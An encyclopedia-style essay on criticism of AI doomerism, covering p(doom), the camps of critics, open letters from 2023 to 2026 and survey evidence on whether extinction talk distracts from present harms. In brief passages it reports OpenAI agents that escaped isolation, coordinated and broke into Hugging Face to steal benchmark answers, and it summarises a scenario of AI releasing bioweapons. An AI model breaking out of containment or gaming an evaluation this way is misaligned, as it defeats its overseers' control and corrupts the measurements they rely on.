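# Criticism of AI Doomerism: Alarm, Credibility and Satire in the Public Debate on Existential Risk

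## Who is called a doomer, and what the critics object to

AI doomerism is a mostly pejorative name for the belief that artificial intelligence is likely to kill humanity or strip it of control over its future. Critics accuse the people who issue such warnings of harming their own cause and the public's trust in science by sounding alarmist. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does today, fails as prediction, cannot be tested, helps AI companies sell their products, paralyses its audience, encourages violence and invites ridicule. Most of these are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can support or undermine them, and a person can accept some and reject others.

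### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never again decide anything important would count. Worry about AI usually starts from superintelligence, a system that outthinks people across a wide range of mental tasks. Singal explains to lay readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the argument does not depend on the machine being malicious. The stock example is the "paperclip maximizer", a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up the world, including people, as raw material.

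P(doom) is the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The shorthand developed in the rationalist community, a movement that tries to reason with less bias, and seems to have first appeared in a 2009 comment on the community's forum, LessWrong. Published figures run from zero (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9 per cent and more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95 per cent. The figures are not directly comparable, because some people have the next ten years in mind, others have the whole century in mind, and some assume that somebody builds a superintelligence.

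Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reports that Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, asked a model to judge whether people were trustworthy from photographs of their faces, and found that racial bias often influenced the answers.

Alarmist framing presents AI mainly through the prospect of catastrophe, in wording that critics think is stronger than the evidence. Much the same fear can be worded very differently. In May 2023, prominent researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The scenario AI 2027, which the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, describes an AI that releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Whether either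 text is alarmist depends on how likely such an outcome is, and the two sides disagree about that.

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker both knows the truth (expertise) and tells it (trustworthiness). A speaker can easily have one without the other. Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI. Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that this makes Coxon a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, but a much weaker one on how the world works outside them. Interviewers seldom draw this distinction. Prospect reported that when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a chance above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered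 "Wow. Oh my god". On trustworthiness, Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to the podcast appearances, book deals and jobs that await people who speak out against AI companies, but grants that this does not invalidate what they say.

### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" predates the debate about AI. By 2008 it was in common use on internet forums about peak oil, where members expected society to collapse once oil production declined, and some called themselves doomers. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word then spread to climate politics. In 2020 the climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist framing", arguing that it leads to the same inaction as outright denial, so the complaint that pessimism is self-defeating also predates the AI debate.

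In April 2023 Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied the label to people as different as Yudkowsky, the technology critic Tristan Harris, and Sam Altman, who as head of OpenAI was building the technology as fast as he could. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that "doomer" worked as a "group signifier" for effective accelerationists, who want AI built as quickly as possible and use the word to dismiss anyone with concerns. That description is now too narrow, because other people use the word too. Marcus, who is not an accelerationist, writes "Doomers" throughout. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who interviewed Hinton and other worried researchers for MIT Technology Review, announced the article on his own site, Obsolete, under the title *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Some people in AI safety also use the word without malice, as shorthand for a cluster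 of beliefs.

Most of the people described as doomers reject the word. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale who studies them, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Opponents of the word object that it turns a revisable estimate into an identity. They also find that users disagree about its meaning. Some apply it to anyone with a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, others to anyone who is seriously worried, and it tends to confuse how likely someone thinks extinction is with which policies that person supports. People who keep using the word reply that the movement has never settled on a name of its own. "AI safety" now covers researchers with quite different aims, and Yudkowsky's substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", did not catch on.

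### From the letters of 2023 to the warnings of 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- Days later, TIME printed an article in which Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.
- May 2023: Hinton's departure from Google, which he left in order to speak freely about the dangers, became public.
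- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- April 2025: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.
- July 2026: a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.
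- September 2026: Coxon resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him in public.

The warnings have grown more urgent. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models were helping. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, then wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, seemed likely in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted the most important data behind METR's figure, and OpenAI's researchers, who published richer data on their own models the same month, found only a small increase on a similar measure. Even within the safety community, most people expect the extreme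 risks in a few years, not a few months.

### Four groups of critics

Researchers who study AI's present harms want laws, money and effort to go to damage that people can already document. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and the public can attend to only so many problems, so treating extinction as a global priority would take effort away from addressing mass surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. They would let research on existential risk continue, but not as a global priority. One of them is a vice president at Google, which shows that this position need not come with hostility to the industry, though it often does. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, thinks that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" lose sight of where power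 lies now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) also charges that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

An older version of this complaint targets longtermism, the view that the long-run future is an ethical priority. Schneier on Security (2023) warned that a dogmatic believer would sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. This objection has less force against the warnings of 2026, which can worry people who aren't longtermists. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

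Sceptics about AI capability dispute the danger itself, and want the public to judge AI by what it demonstrably does. Pinker, who has doubted the doom scenarios in print since 2018, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He mainly argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system, he says, solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series passes human beings. This is a fair reply to the claim that no such scale exists, but it leaves open how much a more intelligent system could do before it had run the experiments, and the doom scenarios depend on its being able to do a great deal.

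Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would go on to kill everyone. His objection has held up better than the claim that the technology is weak. Two of the people TechTarget interviewed spoke of a plateau or a wall, and in September 2026 Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) described language models as souped-up predictive text. Two months later, Mother Jones reported on models that were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. Expert opinion is also less one-sided than it can sound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the species. But when AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about the next hundred years, the median answer for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per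 cent.

Investors, executives and politicians who favour fast development want few new rules. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, called the fearmongering misguided and the fear of job losses overhyped. Trump himself has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, made a more careful case to CMSWire that rules written out of fear may be too expensive for all but the biggest companies to follow. This camp also cites present harms. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) lists fraud, deepfakes and biased outputs as the real risks, but argues that existing law deals with much of this. Stilgoe points to the same kind of harm to argue for more regulation.

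The remaining critics share the fear of catastrophe but object to how the warnings are made. They want the warnings to work, so they ask for sober wording and better evidence. Some would drop p(doom) altogether because it is ambiguous and puts off general audiences. Ajeya Cotra of METR says plainly that AI systems could soon overpower human civilization, but Mother Jones quotes her as agreeing that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers already phrase things mildly in the press to sound sensible.

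### False, insincere, counterproductive

Critics often treat three separate objections as one: that the warnings are false, that the people who issue them do not believe them, and that the warnings do harm. Any one of these can be true of a warning when the other two are not. Hubinger, for example, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. If the true chance is one in a million, his warning is false, but he can still believe it, and a government that listens to him may order tests that catch some lesser danger. If the chance really is above 10 per cent, and another researcher repeats the figure to get on television while privately thinking it absurd, that warning is insincere but correct and perhaps useful. If the figure is right and the speaker honest, the warning still does harm if the audience concludes that nothing can be done and stops supporting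 rules that would have helped.

Calling a claim false requires some care when the claim is a probability, since the world's survival to 2036 would not refute an estimate of 10 per cent. Big Technology therefore argues that nobody can quantify the risk and that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics.

Critics combine the objections in different ways. Marcus thinks the extinction claim is wrong but accepts that people at the companies believe it. He holds that a decade of such talk has made those companies richer, because investors take danger as a sign of power. Big Technology also accepts that the companies' people are sincere, but expects the talk to hurt the companies by leading to pauses in data centre construction and trouble for their stock market plans. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, sets aside whether the claim is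 true and argues that apocalyptic talk, "hysterical or not", may be making political violence worse.

Supporters of fast AI development contradict each other about whether doomers are sincere. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, calls the belief a "doomsday cult" that has taken over the minds of researchers, which implies that they really hold it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has said that large companies are creating the fear because they would rather not compete with open source AI, which implies that it is a tactic. Both men could be right about different people, but a critic can't consistently use both arguments against the same speaker.

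### From a message to an action

Whether a warning does harm depends on how it affects people's beliefs, attention and actions. Someone who receives a warning may change her mind about both the risk and the speaker. She may believe a strange claim because she trusts the speaker, or lose that trust because the claim seems absurd. Her view of the risk may then change how much attention she gives to other problems. Finally, she may do nothing, or she may vote differently, give money, support a law, buy shares, give up or, very rarely, attack someone.

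The complaints about consequences concern different steps between a warning and its effects. The distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk reduces attention to present harms, assumes that people's beliefs about the risk affect what they pay attention to. In the cry-wolf effect, people stop responding because earlier warnings seemed to fail and they now trust the speaker less. Paralysis means that people become afraid but don't act. Evidence about one step is of little use in judging the next. For example, if an experiment finds that readers of an extinction warning become more worried, we can't infer whether a legislature will drop a bill on biased hiring software.

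Campaigners already try to make their warning more credible by choosing who delivers it. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that safety groups were approaching science educators and other online creators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, to take the warning to audiences that already trust them.

Observers also cannot easily infer a belief from an action. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report, investors pushed them 17 per cent above the offer price. The buyers may have disbelieved the warnings, but as The Business Times pointed out, buying also makes sense for someone who takes them seriously, because the shares pay off if the fears are overblown and nothing will matter if they are not.

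## Open letters and what their signatures are taken to mean

Newspapers routinely infer from a signature on an open letter that the signer believes its claims, though some signers don't and a few haven't read it. When they report that a thousand experts have warned about AI, most readers will assume that all of them believe the warning.

The organiser of an open letter writes a short text and asks well-known people to sign it. Their names give the text an authority that the organiser lacks. Journalists then reduce the text and names to a headline, which is all that many people see. Credibility can be lost at any of these steps. The text may contain claims that some signatories reject. A name may be false, or belong to somebody who is famous for something else. The headline may attach the most famous name to a stronger demand than the text contains. If nobody meets the demand, the signatories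 can end up looking naive.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also made fairly ordinary proposals, including audits, watermarks, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

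In the letter's best-remembered passage, the institute asked whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, give them all our jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", build minds that could one day replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. Hardly anyone would answer yes, but the questions assume that these things are possible. In March 2023 that was easy to accept about propaganda and strongly disputed about the replacement of humanity. Asking the questions together allowed the institute to attract people who worried about either, and it gave every kind of critic something to object to.

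Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the letter within days in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each fear in the letter, they named a problem they thought more real. They worried more about people relying on inaccurate chatbots than about deliberate propaganda, more about the exploitation of workers than about the end of all jobs, and more about security holes in existing products than about the loss of civilization. They also expected the letter to backfire, because exaggerating the models' abilities would lead companies to lock them down and make their flaws harder for outsiders to study.

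Their point about security has held up, but so has the fear they took least seriously, that of losing control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to steal the answers to a benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. This was both a security failure and a loss of control, though far short of losing control of civilization.

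The institute's letter also drew criticism from researchers it cited. The letter begins with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cites in support is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned against mistaking a language model's fluent text for understanding. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors published a formal response on 31 March. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already real and come from the people and corporations that deploy it.

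Fortune (2023) opened its report on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with two signatories, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, though the list also included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Some of the signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer, which cited Vice. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters or people with worse motives added names before the staff were ready to check them. The staff tightened the process, but news of the fake signatures had already spread.

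No pause followed the letter. The institute had argued that the proposal could still "help channel the political will" for slower measures, and noted that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics. This is some evidence of influence, although UNESCO's ethical principles are a much weaker measure than a halt in training. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was too little.

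### What the signatories had in mind

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories why they had signed. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the paper for a course, without peer review. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may not be typical, but no better account of the signatories' motives has turned up.

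Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to slow a race that they thought reckless, prompt regulators to act, and make the public pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics in Johannesburg, said that you weigh up such a document, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

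Most of the signatories did not expect the apocalypse. They talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, who would refuse to build a system with even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, was in a minority. Critics attacked the letter for ignoring present harms, but many signatories were worried about those same harms. This makes them look more reasonable than the caricature of them, but it also makes their names weaker evidence that experts fear extinction.

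The published list of the pause letter's signatories includes both Yampolskiy, who is all but certain of catastrophe, and Marcus, who thinks the extinction claim is wrong. From their signatures, we can safely conclude only that both thought the letter was worth publishing.

The number of signatures on the letter is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May 2023, while Struckman and Kupiec, writing not long afterwards, put the number above 50,000. By either count, many people found the text tolerable, but a survey that asks researchers for their own estimates is a much better guide to how many of them expect a catastrophe.

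### Twenty-two words

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach. Its one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a par with work on pandemics and nuclear war. The center cited nobody, so no scholar could disown a citation. Because it did not ask companies to stop anything, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign alongside Hinton and Bengio. The statement was also too short for signatories to say later that they had disagreed with most of it.

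Because it was so short, the statement also left out how likely extinction is, when and how it might happen, and what a government should do about it, so a minister could agree with all of it without changing anything. In an editorial that June, Nature called on people to stop talking about doomsday and deal with the risks of today.

The comparison with nuclear war was also a problem. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found in an earlier survey that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26 per cent disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation asked 1,101 US adults, recruited through the online panel Prolific, to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme. An explanation could fall under several themes.

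| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many of the people in the largest group objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one of them wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the center had left out. Someone who objects on these grounds might still vote for strict rules on AI, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of opposition to the cause. Rethink Priorities also points out that readers may take "alongside" to mean either that AI matters as much as nuclear war or only that it deserves some place in a list of large risks.

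At the bottom of the table, only about ten of the 342 dismissed the fear of AI doom as science fiction. I expect this to surprise anyone who has read the commentary, because columnists dismiss it that way constantly.

The answers are limited evidence because people often invent reasons after the fact and the sample does not represent the country. They also date from 2023 and may reflect the AI of that time. One respondent, for example, argued that Siri struggled to take dictation. Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people did (43.3 against 27.8 per cent), but the researchers had not set out to test this and want a larger study to confirm it.

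### A prohibition, with a prince

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which went much further than its earlier call for a pause. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public is strongly in favour. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000.

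The organisers clearly recruited for breadth. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the actor Stephen Fry. Such a list makes it hard to dismiss the worry as belonging to one party or subculture, but it also draws headlines to the celebrities. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince, who has no expertise in the subject, before the Nobel laureate.

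Signatories disagreed about what they had demanded. One, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since the prohibition would end once the conditions were met. But nobody knows how to meet them yet, so for now the practical result would be a ban.

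The institute weakened its case further by how it presented a poll. The poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Although the 64 per cent was already impressive, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from a hundred, which counts everyone who was undecided, or who wanted only modest rules, as an opponent of the race.

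The AI Safety Newsletter reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticized the statement for not explaining how anyone would carry out a moratorium. It also reports that Scott Alexander and others defended statements of consensus as useful in themselves. Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the next statement nine months later.

### Pacing the Frontier

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Ball explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

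*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), counted 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These people know what the companies are building, so they have expertise that a prince or a film actor lacks. Still, the signatories were a minority of the workforce. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, they made up 9.8 per cent of the people who list Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Not signing doesn't prove disagreement, and those totals include many people who do no research. In a copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, and readers have to take the organisers' word for them.

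CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter's carefully worded request for a means of slowing down as a request to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But CNN's mistake is understandable, because some signatories publicly said they wanted to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

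Opponents mostly talked about China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that no inspector could check what a Chinese lab was doing, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. The signatories had already conceded part of this when they wrote that the tools for such checks don't exist. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build them, and neither a petition nor an assertion that verification is impossible can settle that.

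The AI Daily Brief lists other complaints, including regulatory capture, virtue signalling and the simpler objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The usual reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each keeps going. This argument is good for long pauses but weaker for short ones. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and OpenAI did not wait for its competitors to do the same. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, which makes it harder to present the letter as a staff revolt.

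Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was glad that the statement existed but criticised it from the other side, for "softpedaling". It opens with the claim that AI could help create a much better future, though that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about how likely a bridge is to collapse and begin their joint statement by promising better commutes. He would have preferred the signatories to write that society may need the option to stop. thezvi also preferred that version, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

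I think that exchange gets at the basic problem with the whole form.

 The milder the text, the more people will sign it, and the less each signature tells a reader about what its owner believes.

Mild wording did not win over the people with the power to act. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. When Amodei and Altman went further in September and called for a slowdown, President Trump replied that slowing down would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Beijing dismissed the same calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook.

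### Do scientists lose trust when they take sides?

Two experiments from outside AI suggest that whether scientists lose credibility by campaigning depends on what they campaign for. Critics of these letters often assume that any campaigning damages scientists' credibility.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six versions of a statement by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he argued for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

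Zhang, in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), found a much larger loss of trust. He told some of his 4,260 American participants that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted Nature far less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' views hardly changed.

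Neither experiment involved AI, a warning of extinction or a list of signatures, so they can't show how the pause letter affected anyone's trust in computer scientists. They do make some guesses more reasonable than others. A scientist who warns about AI and asks for action in general terms probably risks little, while one who demands a particular measure may risk more, depending on the measure. Kotcher's results give no simple rule for predicting which measures carry that risk. The danger in Zhang's experiment was party politics. In 2023 AI was not yet a clearly partisan subject in the United States, but a president who calls the AI apocalypse a hoax could make it one, and the next scientists to sign a letter might then lose trust in a way that the signatories of 2023 did not. Inviting both Bannon and Rice was therefore sensible, however the celebrities affected the headlines.

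### Making a private worry public

The best defence of open letters holds even if the signatories agree on little. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A hundred researchers may worry about the speed of AI development but keep quiet because each assumes that colleagues would find the worry absurd. Once their names appear together on a letter, they can see that the assumption was wrong, and raising the subject at work becomes less risky.

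Open letters can also make it easier for people outside the field to take AI risk seriously. The AI Safety Newsletter recalls that critics used to dismiss superintelligence for its lack of mainstream scientific and public support, an objection that is hard to maintain given the lists of signatories from 2023 and 2025. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) describes a warning about the economic consequences of AI that more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published two weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*. A reader of thezvi's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers commented that both letters were very useful, because politicians know they can't judge the subject themselves and credible public signals let them take a wider range of actions. That is one anonymous comment, but Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, made the same argument about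 companies to Struckman and Kupiec. He thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, but admitted that nobody could know whether they had really slowed down.

This defence holds even though Vardi objected to almost every line of the letter. He wanted it on record that AI was too important to leave to the free market, and the letter did that. The defence fails when somebody uses the list of signatures to show that the feared catastrophe is likely, because a respectable worry can still be mistaken. It also gets weaker with repetition. By 2026 everybody who followed the subject knew that Hinton and Bengio were afraid, so another letter signed by them would have added nothing. It was new, though, that more than a thousand employees of competing companies wanted a way to slow down their own work.

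## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

The best-known statement of the distraction hypothesis is Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. The editorial argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a small and rather uniform group of executives and technologists run the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

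*Nature*'s editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that Price and Connelly quote in their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) pokes fun at "AGI Doomster Twitter", but it sided with the doomsters in this case because the editors had dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

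In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care among the harms AI already causes. They accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscience that sends regulators after imaginary dangers. Bender was still critical in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

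The Noema essay by Richards and colleagues gives the clearest account of how the distraction would work. They add to their point about limited laws and attention that people take cues from one another about what matters, so the public tends to fix on one thing at a time. They also expect a focus on extinction to produce the wrong rules. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also get in the way of rules meant to make companies more transparent or prevent monopolies. They grant that talk of rogue superintelligence might be useful for getting policymakers and the public interested in AI safety at all. This concession matters because the same talk could then increase attention to present harms.

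Moving attention away from something isn't always a mistake, either. Richards and colleagues point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, since a strike is improbable and climate change is more pressing. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very improbable. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent will think the attention is justified. Calling it a "distraction" therefore involves a judgement about the size of the risk, and experiments on newspaper readers can't show whether that judgement is right.

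Researchers can still find out whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. People who read about extinction might worry less about biased software. News stories about extinction might replace stories about wrongful arrests. Foundations might spend less money on present harms, and legislatures might pass fewer laws to address them. The evidence is best on individual worry, worse on press coverage, and worst on funding and legislation.

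### What readers worry about

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments on 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't choose the most favorable result later. They recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

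Each study had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

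Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability* to bring each about. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up *likelihood* (whether it would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how much it would matter if it did), so in Study 2 they asked about the two separately. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale.

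| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
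| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
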